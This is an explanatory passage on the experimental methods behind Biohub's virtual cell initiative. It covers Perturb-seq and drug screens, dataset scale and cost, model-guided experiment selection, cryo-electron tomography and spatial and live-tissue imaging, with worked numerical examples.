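The foundation's $125 million programme looks very small next to the headline figure of $1.8 billion, equal to about 7 percent of it. This is partly because of what Biohub and its partners chose to count. The programme is equal to about 10 percent of the $1.3 billion that the partners have yet to spend or had begun spending since April, about 16 percent of the $800 million that was new in October, and more than 40 percent of what Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta promised together.

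The OpenAI Foundation's programme is larger than the $100 million that Biohub set aside for research outside Biohub, which may be the most useful comparison for a university laboratory looking for a grant. Laboratories may also be able to get money from the Department of Energy or the three companies, but Biohub has not said how much of those contributions will be open to applicants.

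## How will it measure the way cells respond to change?

According to NIH, the interventional data that Biohub and its partners emphasize will require technology for studying cells "at scales and speeds that current instruments cannot capture". Biohub has described the experiments only in general terms, but the basic methods already exist. When it introduced the Broad Institute as a partner in April, Biohub (2026) named two as particularly relevant, Perturb-seq and optical pooled screening. Both usually change genes, and laboratories run similar experiments with drugs.

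### Perturb-seq, step by step

Perturb-seq combines CRISPR, a technology for changing chosen genes, with single-cell RNA sequencing. Aviv Regev and Jonathan Weissman led the team that introduced it in December 2016, according to *High‐Content CRISPR Screening*. An early experiment targeted 24 genes in dendritic cells, a type of immune cell, according to *CRISPRing through time*. Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022) extended the method to genome scale in *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*.

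The experiment begins with a library of guide RNAs, short RNAs that each match part of one gene. Inside the cell, a guide leads a protein called Cas9 to its matching gene, and Cas9 cuts the DNA, which usually disables the gene. In a milder version, CRISPR interference, the protein blocks the gene without cutting the DNA, so the cell makes much less RNA from that gene. Researchers usually include several guides for each gene, because some work poorly, and add control guides that match no gene.

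The researchers load the guides into disabled viruses and add the mixture to a large pool of cells. Pooling makes the method affordable because one dish can hold thousands of experiments. But the researchers can't control which guide enters which cell, so they have to find out afterwards. They also want each cell to receive only one guide, because otherwise they couldn't tell which change had caused the response.

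The solution is to use very little virus. If viruses enter cells at random, with an average of λ per cell, the share of cells that receive exactly k of them is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

With an average of 0.3 guides per cell, about 74 percent of cells receive no guide, 22 percent receive one and 4 percent receive more. Of the cells that receive any, 86 percent have just one. Lowering the average to 0.2 raises that share to 90 percent but leaves 82 percent of all cells without a guide. The usual range in ovarian cancer screens is 0.3 to 0.5, according to *Revealing genetic drivers of ovarian cancer and chemoresistance*.

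The virus also carries a gene for antibiotic resistance or a fluorescent protein, which lets the researchers remove the cells it didn't infect. They then wait, because a cell that has stopped making a protein still contains some it made earlier. *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* describes an experiment in which the researchers aimed to infect about 30 percent of the cells, picked out the fluorescent ones after three days and prepared them for sequencing after eight.

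Next, a machine encloses each cell in a droplet with a tiny bead. The bead carries many short pieces of DNA that share one barcode, a sequence that differs from droplet to droplet. Chemicals in the droplet break the cell open and copy its RNA into DNA, and every copy picks up the barcode. Researchers can sequence the copies from thousands of cells together and use the barcodes to tell which cell each copy came from.

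The standard chemistry captures RNA by a tail that guides lack, so it misses them. The 2016 team therefore gave each virus a second barcode, unique to its guide, that sequencing could detect. Newer chemistry can capture the guides directly. Software then matches each cell to its guide and discards cells whose match is uncertain.

Finally, the researchers compare cells that received a given guide with cells that received a control guide. Both groups grew in the same dish and went through the same sequencing, so most other differences between them should cancel out.

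### How many cells each comparison needs

Sequencing captures only a small part of a cell's RNA, so a reliable comparison requires many cells. Suppose it captures an average of one molecule of some gene per cell. In 100 cells the total will be about 100, and chance will typically move it up or down by about 10, the square root of 100. If a guide halves the gene's activity, the total falls to about 50, which is easy to see, but a 10 percent drop would be hard to tell from chance variation.

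For a less active gene, with an average of one captured molecule in every ten cells, the total in 100 cells is about 10, give or take 3, so even a halving is hard to distinguish from chance. Counts also vary because the cells themselves differ, so the true uncertainty is larger.

*Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function* reports the results of a recent screen of T cells that targeted 7,664 genes. The researchers sequenced 2.6 million cells and kept about 2.05 million, with a median of 402 cells for each targeted gene. About 79 percent of the guides clearly reduced the activity of their target.

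The team found 96,762 significant changes in gene activity across 7,300 perturbations, using a threshold at which about one in ten would be a false alarm. On average, each perturbation changed 13 of the roughly 8,000 genes examined. Most measurements in such a dataset therefore show little or no detectable change, which helps explain why a model that always predicts "no change" can be hard to beat.

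### What Perturb-seq misses

Because sequencing destroys the cell, Perturb-seq compares groups of cells rather than following one cell through a change. If half the control cells have 10 molecules of some RNA and half have 20, and the treated cells show the same split, the treatment may have done nothing. It may also have moved every cell with 10 to 20 and every cell with 20 to 10. The counts for this gene would be the same in both cases, though other genes may help show which happened.

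Researchers can follow a response over time only by preparing a full set of cells for each time point and destroying each set at a different time. *Perturb-seq reveals TCF7 as a transcriptional link* collected cells 6, 12 and 18 hours after switching on a signal.

A screen can also miss the strongest responses. If cells need a gene to survive, many that lose it will die before sequencing, and the survivors may be the ones in which the guide worked poorly. Pooling can make genes that cells use to communicate look less important than they are, because a cell that stops releasing a signal may still receive it from neighbours with other guides.

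The guides' incomplete suppression of their target genes is partly an advantage. *X-Atlas/Orion* describes eight million cells from two screens that targeted every human protein-coding gene. The amount of guide RNA in a cell roughly indicated how strongly the guide had suppressed its target, so the researchers could compare weak and strong suppression of the same gene. Many drugs only partly block their targets, so this may be more useful for drug research than only comparing cells with the gene on and off.

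### Drug screens

A drug doesn't carry a genetic barcode, so researchers have to keep each treatment in its own small well and label the cells afterwards. They can still save money by putting many kinds of cell in every well. Tahoe Therapeutics, a California company formerly called Vevo, did this for Tahoe-100M, a dataset of 100 million cells.

The company mixed 50 cancer cell lines into what *Tahoe-100M* calls a "cell village". According to Parse Biosciences' *Unleashing the Power of AI-driven Drug Discovery*, it treated the mixture for 24 hours with 379 drugs, each at three concentrations. Researchers then separated the cells and preserved them chemically. Because all 50 lines received a given drug in the same well, differences between their responses are less likely to come from differences in handling.

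Parse, which supplied the sequencing method, labels cells without droplets. It divides the cells among many wells, adds a different label to each well, then mixes the cells and divides them again. After several rounds, each cell has a combination of labels that few or no other cells share. Three rounds with 96 wells give 96³ combinations, or about 885,000, and more wells or rounds allow for many more cells. Tahoe-100M used batches of more than 10 million cells.

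Drug screens record the kind of intervention that medicine uses, including the effect of dose. They isolate causes less well, since many drugs act on several proteins and most proteins have no drug that acts on them. By the end of the 24-hour wait, a cell may have adapted to the drug or died, and Tahoe-100M cannot show what it did in the first hour.

### Optical pooled screens

Like Perturb-seq, an optical pooled screen starts with a library of guides and a pool of cells, but researchers photograph the cells instead of sequencing all their RNA. The largest example in the initiative's field is probably PERISCOPE, which covered more than 20,000 genes and 30 million cells, according to *A genome-wide atlas of human cell morphology*.

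The PERISCOPE team stained several parts of each cell with fluorescent dyes and photographed them under a microscope. It then removed some of the stain and read each cell's barcode in place, using a chemical reaction that reveals one letter per round as a coloured spot. Photographing the spots after each round gave the sequence. Nine rounds can distinguish 4⁹, or about 262,000, barcodes.

The images show features that RNA counts cannot, such as a cell's shape and the arrangement of its internal compartments. The team used the images to work out the function of a little-known gene, TMEM251. Its protein helps deliver enzymes to the lysosome, where the cell breaks down waste. When this delivery fails, the cell can look different without an obvious change in its RNA.

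However, an image doesn't show which of the cell's thousands of genes became more or less active, and two perturbations can make cells look alike for different reasons. A virtual cell would ideally learn from both kinds of screen, but the images and the RNA counts come from different cells, so a model has to connect them through the perturbations they share. Images can also record where molecules are, which is the main purpose of spatial transcriptomics.

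### The largest datasets so far

Rives said in the Reuters story published by KSL that existing collections contain hundreds of millions of cells, but that an accurate model will need billions and eventually trillions. Much of the existing data is observational, and the largest collections overlap, as do the datasets within CELLxGENE. For example, the Arc Institute's Virtual Cell Atlas includes both Tahoe-100M and another collection of more than 502 million cells, according to *Virtual cells*.

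Two larger perturbation datasets are on the way. In January 2026, Tahoe, Arc and Biohub announced a joint drug dataset with more than 120 million cells and 225,000 combinations of drug and patient (Biohub, 2026). The same month, Illumina (2026), which makes DNA sequencing machines, introduced its Billion Cell Atlas with AstraZeneca, Merck and Eli Lilly as founding participants. Illumina intends to expand the atlas to five billion cells within three years. Despite the similar name, this commercial atlas is separate from Biohub's Billion Cells Project.

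| Dataset | Cells | Perturbations | Kinds of cell | Cells per combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tahoe-100M (2025) | 100 million | 1,100 drug treatments | 50 cancer cell lines | About 1,800 |
| T cell screen by Marson's team (2026) | 22 million | 12,748 genes switched off | One, from four donors in three conditions | About 140 |
| Tahoe, Arc and Biohub (planned) | More than 120 million | 225,000 drug–patient combinations in total | Cells representing many patients | About 530 |
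| Illumina Billion Cell Atlas (under way) | 1 billion planned | 20,000 genes, each switched on and off | 250 | 100 |

The last column is a simple average that counts the four donors and three conditions of the T cell screen separately. Illumina says it has sequenced more than 150 million cells so far, about 15 percent of the planned billion.

The joint drug dataset would have only slightly more cells than Tahoe-100M but over four times as many combinations. This is a sensible trade for training a model, because spreading the cells across four times as many combinations gives it four times as many different examples. Measuring four times as many cells per combination would only halve the counting noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of cells.

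This has a limit, because each example still has to be reliable. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) note in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* that repeats of a perturbation experiment often agree only modestly, especially when the effect is weak. Biohub will therefore have to pay to repeat some experiments as well as to test new conditions, even though the repeats won't increase the number of perturbations it can report.

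### Why nobody can test every combination

Some round, purely illustrative numbers show how large a complete catalogue would be. Suppose that biologists wanted to switch off each of 20,000 genes in each of 400 cell types, with 100 cells for every combination:

20,000 × 400 × 100 = 800 million cells

That project is large but possible, and somewhat smaller than Illumina's. Switching off every pair of genes as well would mean testing 20,000 × 19,999 / 2 pairs, or about 200 million. At 100 cells per pair, that would take 20 billion cells for one cell type and 8 trillion for all 400. Adding two more time points would triple the total, even without drugs, doses or combinations of three genes.

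The cost is hard to estimate because developers seldom publish a price per cell. Tahoe, Arc and Biohub described each partner's contribution to their dataset only as a "multi-million-dollar commitment". Read literally, that means at least $2 million each, or $6 million in total, which is at least 5 cents for each of 120 million cells. At 5 cents, the single-gene catalogue would cost $40 million. The pairs would cost $1 billion for one cell type and $400 billion for all 400, about 300 times what the initiative's partners have committed to new work.

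Prices will probably fall, but storage would also be a problem. Illumina has generated 3.1 petabytes of data from its first 150 million cells, or about 20 megabytes per cell. At that rate, 8 trillion cells would produce about 160,000 petabytes.

Even Rives's "eventually trillions" would therefore fall far short of a complete catalogue, and somebody has to choose which experiments to run.

### How models can help choose experiments

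One approach is to alternate between predicting and measuring. Researchers train a model on the data they have and use it to predict the results of experiments they haven't done. They run the experiments that look most informative, add the results to the training data and repeat. To find informative experiments, they can train several versions of the model from different random starting points and look for experiments where the versions' predictions differ. Where the predictions match, another measurement is less likely to be informative, although all the versions could be wrong in the same way.

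Pairs of genes show how much this could save. On a logarithmic scale, a simple first guess is that the effects of two changes add up. The interaction is whatever is left over:

interaction = effect of A and B together − effect of A − effect of B

If switching off gene A halves the activity of gene C, and switching off gene B also halves it, then switching off both should leave a quarter. An experiment that finds a quarter adds little to the two single-gene results. If gene C instead stops altogether, or its activity doesn't change, then A and B interact in a way that a model needs to learn. If a model could pick out the one pair in a thousand most likely to behave unexpectedly, testing only those pairs would reduce the 8 trillion cells to 8 billion, which is not far from what Illumina plans.

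Nobody knows whether a model can choose that well. The best recent evidence comes from the narrower task of finding a few perturbations with a desired effect. Wang and colleagues wanted to make thyroid cancer cells display more of the protein GPNMB, so that engineered immune cells could recognise and kill them. They used their model, CellGemma, to simulate switching off each gene and adding each of 15,000 compounds. They then tested some of the most promising perturbations in the laboratory, choosing ones the model had not seen in training.

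Some of the compounds increased GPNMB on the cancer cells and helped the immune cells kill them, though the effects differed between cell lines. This is good evidence that a model can narrow a list of experiments too long to run into a short, useful one. How much work the model saves depends on how many hits the same number of randomly chosen compounds would have produced.

A drug company searching for hits wants to test the compounds most likely to work, but Biohub is choosing training data and also needs experiments that expose its models' mistakes. A dataset of only promising compounds would teach a model little about the ones that fail. Biohub would benefit from spending part of its budget on randomly chosen combinations, which would also provide a fairer test of the finished models.

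### Do cultured cells behave like cells in the body?

Most large screens use cell lines, populations that can keep dividing in the laboratory for years. Many came from tumours, including all 50 in Tahoe-100M. Researchers use them because they are cheap, uniform and easy to infect with viruses. But cell lines have often lost some normal abilities, and they grow in a dish without the blood supply, neighbouring tissue and immune system found in the body, so even a model that predicted their responses perfectly could be wrong about how a patient would respond.

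Deepti Shroff writes in *Illumina’s billion cell atlas tries to solve artificial intelligence’s data bottleneck* (2026) that large, consistent maps of how cell lines respond could still help companies drop poor drug targets early, even though cell lines may be imperfect stand-ins for patients. This argument is most convincing for machinery that nearly all cells share, such as the parts that build proteins, and much weaker for processes that depend on a cell's particular job or surroundings.

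Biohub accepts that it will need a wider range of material. Tom Sercu, its vice president of AI and engineering, calls for data from different organisms, model systems and cell states, according to GEN's *Virtual cells go multiscale to predict complex biology*. Several alternatives to standard cell lines exist, but each makes the experiments harder in some way.

Primary cells, taken directly from people, are the most established. Emma Dann, who helped lead the screen of 22 million T cells, said these cells can still respond to the signals that activate the immune system, according to Gladstone Institutes. ACIR's *Genome-scale perturb-seq in primary human CD4+ T cells* describes how this allowed the team to compare resting cells with cells 8 and 48 hours after stimulation, which a screen in an ordinary cancer line could not have done.

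But primary T cells survive for only a limited time in culture and take up viruses poorly, according to *Decoding Immune Disease*. The screen of 7,664 genes also found that CRISPR interference suppresses genes less strongly in them than in long-lived cell lines. And T cells are among the easier primary cells to obtain, because donors can give blood, while few people can donate living neurons or heart muscle.

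Stem cells offer a way around the shortage. Scientists can turn a person's skin or blood cells into induced pluripotent stem cells, which can develop into almost any type of cell. Illumina is using them to make beating heart muscle cells for its atlas. 刘 (2026) reported in *人类诱导多能干细胞全基因组功能图谱绘成* that a team led by the University of California, San Diego, switched off 11,692 genes in the stem cells themselves and measured the effects in more than 2.5 million cells. *A genome-scale single-cell CRISPRi map of trans gene regulation* describes another group's genome-scale screen, which used stem cells from many donors to find out how a person's genetic background alters the response.

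Cells made from stem cells often resemble those of a fetus more than those of an adult. Organoids, small three-dimensional tissues that scientists usually grow from stem cells, restore some of the contact between different types of cell. But they vary more from one to the next, and guides and drugs may not reach the cells in the middle. The tissue-engineering tools that Biohub is building could make such experiments more consistent.

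The most realistic option is to change cells inside a living animal, where they keep their normal neighbours and connections. The company PerturbAI has released a CRISPR atlas of 8 million cells from across the brain, made in living tissue, according to Barchart's *PerturbAI launches from stealth*. But researchers can't run a genome-wide CRISPR screen inside a person, so they have to choose between human cells outside the body and animal cells inside a living body. A model trained on both could learn how responses differ between a dish and a living body, but only if enough of the same perturbations appear in both datasets.

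## How will it record where molecules and cells are?

Single-cell RNA sequencing doesn't record where a cell sat in the tissue or where a molecule sat in the cell, because researchers separate the cells from their neighbours and then break each one open. Both positions can change a cell's response. A T cell beside a tumour receives different signals from one in the blood, and a protein that switches on genes can do so only where the DNA is.

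Biohub plans to spend part of its $400 million on instruments that preserve information about where molecules and cells are. No single instrument can cover every scale, because a centimetre of tissue is about two million times as wide as a typical protein. In *5 ways imaging and AI are capturing biology across billion-fold scales*, Scott Fraser, Biohub's president of imaging, describes a suite of tools that would together cover a billion-fold range of sizes and of times. Some of these tools already produce data, but several that Biohub emphasises are still in development.

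### How cryo-electron tomography works

Cryo-electron tomography covers the smallest scale. Researchers grow cells on a tiny grid, freeze them, cut them thin and photograph them from many angles with an electron microscope, according to *Workflow for Fluorescence-Targeted Lamella Milling From Vitrified Cells*.

The usual way to freeze cells is to plunge the grid holding them into liquid ethane. The sample can be no more than 10 micrometres thick, or its centre will cool too slowly and ice crystals will form. A high-pressure freezer can handle samples a few hundred micrometres thick, including small pieces of tissue, as *There and back again* explains.

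Most cells are still too thick for electrons to pass through cleanly. A beam of ions (charged atoms) therefore cuts away frozen material from above and below, leaving a slice called a lamella that is usually 100 to 300 nanometres thick. A 150-nanometre slice through the middle of a round cell 10 micrometres across contains about 2 percent of the cell's volume, and the beam destroys much of the rest.

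The microscope then photographs the slice at a series of tilts. A single image is like a shadow, in which molecules at different depths overlap. Tilting separates them. If a molecule is at horizontal position x and height z, then at tilt angle θ it appears at

x′ = x cos θ + z sin θ

If one molecule is 100 nanometres directly above another, the two overlap in an untilted image but appear 50 nanometres apart at a tilt of 30 degrees. Software aligns the images from different tilts and combines them into a three-dimensional picture called a tomogram, much as a hospital CT scanner combines X-ray images.

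The slice can't be tilted all the way round, because the electrons' path through it grows with 1/cos θ, where θ is the tilt angle. A slice 150 nanometres thick is effectively 300 nanometres thick at 60 degrees and more than 860 at 80. The tomogram therefore lacks views from some angles and is blurrier in one direction than in the others. Electrons also damage the sample, so each image has to use few of them and comes out faint and noisy.

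### The resolution inside cells today

Biologists measure resolution in ångströms (Å), and smaller values mean finer detail. One ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, or about the width of an atom. Biohub's raw tomograms have a resolution of 30 to 40 Å, according to its *Dynamic Structural Cell Biology*. That is enough to recognise a ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, which is about 300 Å across, but a small protein may appear only as a blur.

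To get much finer detail, researchers find many copies of the same molecule, cut each one out of its tomogram, rotate them all to the same orientation and average them. If the noise in the copies is independent, averaging divides it by the square root of the number of copies, while the molecule's shape remains.

The largest published example in a single species is probably a dataset on *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, a single-celled green alga. Kelley, Khavnekar and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Toward community-driven visual proteomics with large-scale cryo-electron tomography of Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*. They first averaged about 6,000 ribosomes and reached a resolution of 5.5 Å. Averaging about 140,000, roughly 23 times as many, improved the resolution to 4.0 Å.

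Subramaniam, Kühlbrandt and Henderson (2026), in *Cryo-EM*, report that averages of ribosomes in human cells grown in the laboratory are now approaching a resolution of 2 Å. They write that the spiral sections of a protein become visible at about 7 Å, most of the side chains that distinguish one amino acid from another at about 3 Å, and individual water molecules at about 2 Å.

In October, Biohub said that cryo-electron tomography "resolves near-atomic detail inside the cell". It does so for ribosomes, which are large and extremely common, but only after averaging many copies. It doesn't do so for most proteins, or for any single molecule in a raw tomogram. In April, Biohub had said more cautiously that its technology *will* resolve atomic detail.

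Averaging also hides the differences between molecules, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to model cells. An average of 140,000 ribosomes shows only their typical shape. Kelley and colleagues could recover some of the differences by sorting the copies into groups, such as free ribosomes and ribosomes attached to a membrane, but this requires even more copies because it divides them among the groups.

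### Why throughput matters

Kelley and colleagues collected 2,991 series of tilted images in 42 overnight sessions and kept 1,829 of the resulting tomograms. They discarded the rest mainly because the cells had frozen badly. Cutting each slice took about 23 minutes. The raw and processed data fill 32 terabytes, or about 17 gigabytes per usable tomogram.

These rates are better than most laboratories could expect. The team cut and imaged the samples at the research facilities of Thermo Fisher Scientific, which makes the equipment and employed several of the researchers. The alga is also unusually easy to image. For tissue, *Optimized tissue sample preparation for cryo-electron tomography using serial lift-out* puts the expected yield at about seven good slices a day.

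In most of the team's tests, about 20,000 copies of a molecule were enough for a resolution better than 10 Å. Ribosomes appeared more than 200 times in each tomogram, so this was easy. A molecule that appeared only once per tomogram would need

20,000 tomograms ÷ 44 usable tomograms per night ≈ 460 nights

of microscope time, even if the researchers found every copy and could use them all. They would also have about 350 terabytes of data to store. Repeating the work for diseased cells, or for cells that had received a drug, would take as long again for each condition.

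Rare structures are hard to capture. Only 16 of the 1,829 tomograms contained centrioles, which help organise the cell's internal skeleton, even though the researchers had chosen where to point the microscope. *Cryo-FIB–enabled 3D imaging of biological specimens* therefore identifies the main bottleneck as making good slices that contain the target. One remedy is to make the target glow and watch it with a light microscope while the ion beam cuts. Biohub has used this to capture centrioles.

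Thinner slices would improve the images, but only up to a point. Slices of cells are typically two to six times as thick as samples of purified protein, and *Optimized cryo-FIB milling strategy to generate thin, minimally damaged biological lamellae* estimates that the extra thickness raises the smallest mass researchers can align by 30 to 200 percent. But the ion beam damages the surfaces it cuts. Kelley and colleagues found damage up to 30 nanometres deep. Damage that deep on both sides would leave 90 nanometres undamaged in a 150-nanometre slice and only 40 in a 100-nanometre slice.

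### Finding molecules automatically

Someone also has to find and identify each molecule in the tomogram, a task known as particle picking. In *CryoET Data Portal featured in Nature Methods, new AI/ML challenge*, Biohub reported in 2024 that the method could produce thousands of tomograms in less than a week, but that labelling them by hand could take months or years. The alga team was slower, at about 500 tilt series every seven nights, but even that is far too many to label by hand.

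The standard automatic method is template matching. Software slides a known shape through the tomogram, tries it in many orientations and marks where it fits best. This works well for ribosomes. But when Kelley and colleagues used it to find Rubisco, the enzyme that plants and algae use to capture carbon dioxide, only 14,000 of about 240,000 candidates, or 6 percent, went into the final average. For nucleosomes, which are segments of DNA wound around proteins, they kept 11 percent.

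Those averages were still good, at 7.5 and 9.6 Å. But many of the discarded candidates were real molecules, so the remaining copies can't show how the molecules are arranged in the cell. This is a serious problem for a virtual cell, because a model that has to learn where molecules are needs the positions of nearly all of them. A method that produces a sharp average from a small sample doesn't provide those positions.

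Neural networks may do better. In November 2024 Biohub's imaging institute began a three-month contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Contestants had to find five kinds of molecule in hundreds of tomograms, according to *Lessons learned from a Kaggle challenge for particle picking in cryo-electron tomography*. Biohub reported that more than 1,100 people took part.

*SemiETPicker* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) addresses the shortage of labels by training one network on the few tomograms that people have labelled, then using its guesses on unlabelled tomograms to help train a second. On Biohub's data, this raised the F1 score by 10 percent over methods that used labelled data alone. The F1 score combines the share of picks that are correct with the share of real molecules found. The improvement is useful, but five kinds of protein are a small fraction of the many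 thousands in a human cell.

### The laser phase plate

In Biohub's *Making the invisible visible*, Fraser estimates that researchers can image fewer than 1 percent of human proteins inside cells and about 10 percent in purified form. Most proteins are too small to stand out. They hardly absorb electrons, so they cast almost no shadow, but they slightly shift the phase of the electron waves (the position of the peaks and troughs). A phase plate turns those shifts into differences in brightness.

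Earlier phase plates put a solid film in the path of the electrons, and the electrons damaged the film. Holger Müller and Robert Glaeser at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed using a laser beam instead. Light barely affects electrons, so the laser has to be extremely intense. To reach that intensity, the light bounces almost 10,000 times between two mirrors less than an inch apart. Biohub gave Müller a grant in 2021 and built its own version with two crossed beams, according to Biohub's *Microscope Breakthrough Will Open Unprecedented View into Our Cells* (2026).

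The Berkeley team tested its device on purified proteins. The device helped a great deal with haemoglobin, which is near the lower size limit for today's microscopes, but very little with a larger enzyme that was already easy to image. Biohub imaged a purified iron-storage protein at 1.8 Å and showed better contrast in frozen bacteria.

Neither team has reported tomography of intact human cells with the device. In June 2026 Bridget Carragher, Biohub's technical director of imaging, hoped to begin collecting such data by the end of the year. Biohub's suggestion that the device could reveal more than half of the proteins that carry out cellular functions is therefore a forecast. With the device and better software, Biohub aims for a resolution of 15 to 20 Å in raw tomograms. This would roughly halve the present figure but, without averaging, still fall well short of atomic detail.

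Carragher has described cryo-electron tomography as being in "demonstration mode, not experimentation mode". A biologist can use it to produce a remarkable picture, but can't yet ask a question, collect data for a few weeks and try again. The initiative needs to be able to repeat experiments this way to compare cells under many conditions.

### Imaging whole cells and mapping proteins

A tomogram shows molecules in only a very small part of a cell, so researchers need other methods to image the surroundings. One is block-face imaging, in which a beam shaves a frozen sample layer by layer and an electron microscope photographs each new surface. Kelley and colleagues used 335 layers, each 20 nanometres thick, to image an entire alga. Biohub aims to develop this method to show all the major components of whole cells and tissues at nanometre resolution.

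Light microscopes can show where a chosen protein is in a whole cell, usually by making it glow. They normally blur anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, so they can place a protein in the nucleus or at the cell's surface but can't show exactly which molecules it touches. RNA counts don't show where proteins are at all, and a cell can change its behaviour by moving a protein from one compartment to another without making more of it.

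Two existing collections provide location data: OpenCell, Biohub's own map of proteins in human cells, and the Human Protein Atlas. The atlas has established procedures for producing protein measurements and images, and Biohub expects these to help connect protein data with RNA data from cells and tissues. The atlas's next phase is to include measurements across the whole set of proteins, and its planned perturbation experiments could show which proteins move in response to a drug.

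Biohub also plans to use OpenCell and data on which proteins bind to each other to help identify objects in tomograms. If a blurry shape fits two proteins equally well, and one is nine times as common in that part of the cell, the software could give the more common one a 90 percent probability. But disease sometimes moves a protein to the wrong place, and software that relies too heavily on where proteins normally are could miss the change a researcher is looking for.

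### Spatial transcriptomics

Spatial transcriptomics measures RNA and records where it is in the tissue. The Human Cell Atlas plans to use it for its three-dimensional maps, and the Broad Institute has developed several versions. They fall into two families, and both normally use thin slices of preserved tissue, so the cells are dead.

Imaging-based methods find RNA molecules under a microscope. Researchers add fluorescent probes that stick to the RNA of chosen genes, photograph the glowing spots, wash the probes off and repeat. Each gene has its own pattern of light and dark across the rounds, which identifies it. These methods can locate individual molecules, but researchers usually have to choose the genes in advance. If they choose too many, the spots overlap and become hard to tell apart. Larger areas also take longer, because the microscope must photograph the whole area in every round.

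Sequencing-based methods place the tissue on a surface covered with short pieces of DNA, each with a barcode that marks its position. RNA from the tissue sticks to the nearest pieces, and a sequencing machine reads the RNA and barcodes together. These methods can measure most genes without researchers having to choose them beforehand, but the spacing of the barcodes limits how precisely they can locate the RNA.

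Measuring smaller areas gives more spatial detail but captures less RNA in each area. If each cell occupies a square of 10 by 10 micrometres, a round spot 50 micrometres across covers about 20 cells and gives only their average. Squares 2 micrometres wide would divide each cell into 25 parts, but each part would contain only about a twenty-fifth of the cell's RNA, and many genes would show up as zero. Researchers often have to combine neighbouring squares to get a usable count.

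Mapping tissue in three dimensions takes much more work than mapping a single slice, because a cube one centimetre wide makes 1,000 slices, each 10 micrometres thick. Researchers could measure every tenth slice and estimate the rest, which would leave only 100 slices to measure but could miss small structures between them.

### Microscopy of living tissue

Light microscopy of living tissue can follow the same cell through a response, which none of these methods can normally do. Biohub is developing microscopes that can observe "millions to billions of cells" this way. If each cell fills a cube 10 micrometres wide, a million cells make up a cubic millimetre of tissue and a billion make up a cubic centimetre.

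The first difficulty in imaging a cubic centimetre of tissue is that most tissue scatters light, so images become dimmer and more blurred with depth. This is one reason researchers often work with zebrafish embryos, which are small and nearly transparent. They use light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate one thin layer at a time and so expose the rest of the animal to less light. In 2022 Biohub introduced one called DaXi, which could image a volume about 18 times as large as earlier models could. CZ Biohub has already put time-lapse recordings of whole zebrafish embryos online, with tracks of the cells' movements.

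Speed is another difficulty. Today's microscopes trade resolution against field of view, and speed against depth, according to Biohub's *Multi-dimensional imaging*. If a microscope scans a large volume slowly, cells will move before it finishes. Brighter light allows faster scanning but can harm the cells.

Fraser says that Biohub is refining plans to analyse billions of cells a week. One billion a week is about 1,650 every second. He gave no data volumes and didn't say that these would be cells in living tissue, which are much harder to image than cells flowing past a camera one by one. Some illustrative numbers suggest how much data living tissue would produce. With one measurement every half micrometre in each direction, a cell takes 8,000 measurements. At two bytes each, a billion cells need

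10⁹ × 8,000 × 2 bytes = 16 terabytes

for one colour at one moment. One such image every minute for a day would come to about 23 petabytes, more than seven times what Illumina has generated for its cell atlas so far. Halving the distance between measurements would multiply this by eight. Biohub would probably have to analyse much of the data as it arrived and keep only part of it.

Software must then follow each cell from one image to the next. If it gets this right 99.9 percent of the time, 37 percent of the tracks will still be correct after 1,000 images (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Cells that touch or divide are especially easy to confuse.

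Fraser argues that watching a living system closely is more efficient and more revealing than breaking it to see what fails. This is in tension with the initiative's emphasis on interventions. A film can show which event came first, but like other observational data, on its own it is weak evidence that one event caused another. Living-tissue microscopy would be most useful for filming cells before and after a perturbation. A film would usually show only a few labelled molecules, although Biohub is building microscopes that can identify parts of a cell without labels.

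### Tools for engineering cells and tissues

Some of the engineering tools that the $400 million covers would make the measurements above easier. In October Biohub widened the tools' scope from molecules, cells and tissues to whole organisms.

Biohub is developing a label for cryo-electron tomography that joins an engineered protein to a gold nanoparticle, which stands out in an electron microscope because gold is dense. If the label attached reliably to a small protein, researchers could find that protein without having to recognise its shape. They would still have to check that the label didn't change where the protein went.

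At larger scales, engineered tissues could give cells more realistic neighbours than a dish does and still be thin enough to image. Engineered organisms could carry glowing markers in many types of cell at once. Researchers already make simple versions of both, but Biohub hasn't said which tools it will build first or how it will judge them.

### The Department of Energy's instruments

Most of the equipment that the department is offering already exists, but Biohub hasn't specified which of the initiative's experiments will use it.

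X-rays could help with small proteins, which electron microscopes handle worst. Proteins below 50 kilodaltons (a unit of molecular mass) account for less than 2 percent of published electron-microscope reconstructions, according to Subramaniam and colleagues. Researchers use X-rays to work out a protein's structure from crystals, which is generally easier for small proteins. Structures from X-ray work could serve as templates for finding molecules in tomograms, though AlphaFold's predictions can increasingly serve the same purpose. Neutrons are good at detecting hydrogen, which X-rays barely detect, so they could add detail about water and hydrogen atoms in purified samples. Neither technique would normally show where a protein is inside a cell.

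More electron microscopes would relieve the shortage of imaging time. Ten equally good machines would cut the 460 nights calculated above to 46. The department already has suitable facilities. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Built for Discovery* (2026) marked the fifth anniversary of one of them in August.

Autonomous laboratories use robots to carry out experiments and software to choose the next ones. They could run the cycles of prediction and measurement that a perturbation programme needs, or take over repetitive steps in preparing samples. The alga team already used a robot to load up to 12 grids and equipment that cut slices automatically, but people still selected the cells and the places to image.

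Supercomputers could reconstruct tomograms, search them for molecules and train models on the results. The Department of Energy (2026) lists Frontier, Aurora and Perlmutter among its machines and includes the newer Discovery and Doudna on its timeline. Supercomputers can speed up the analysis but can't restore detail that the microscope didn't record.

### The methods compared

The table separates what researchers can do now from what Biohub or its partners hope to develop.

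| Method | What it measures | Scale | Does the cell survive? | Present limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryo-electron tomography | Shapes and positions of molecules | Thin slices of cells | No | Fewer than 1% of proteins; slow | Existing; routine use for most proteins is a goal |
| Tomography with a laser phase plate | The same, with better contrast | Thin slices of cells | No | No reported tomography of intact human cells | Development goal |
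| Block-face imaging | Internal structure | Whole cells and tissue | No | Contrast and fine detail | Existing; nanometre detail across tissue is a goal |
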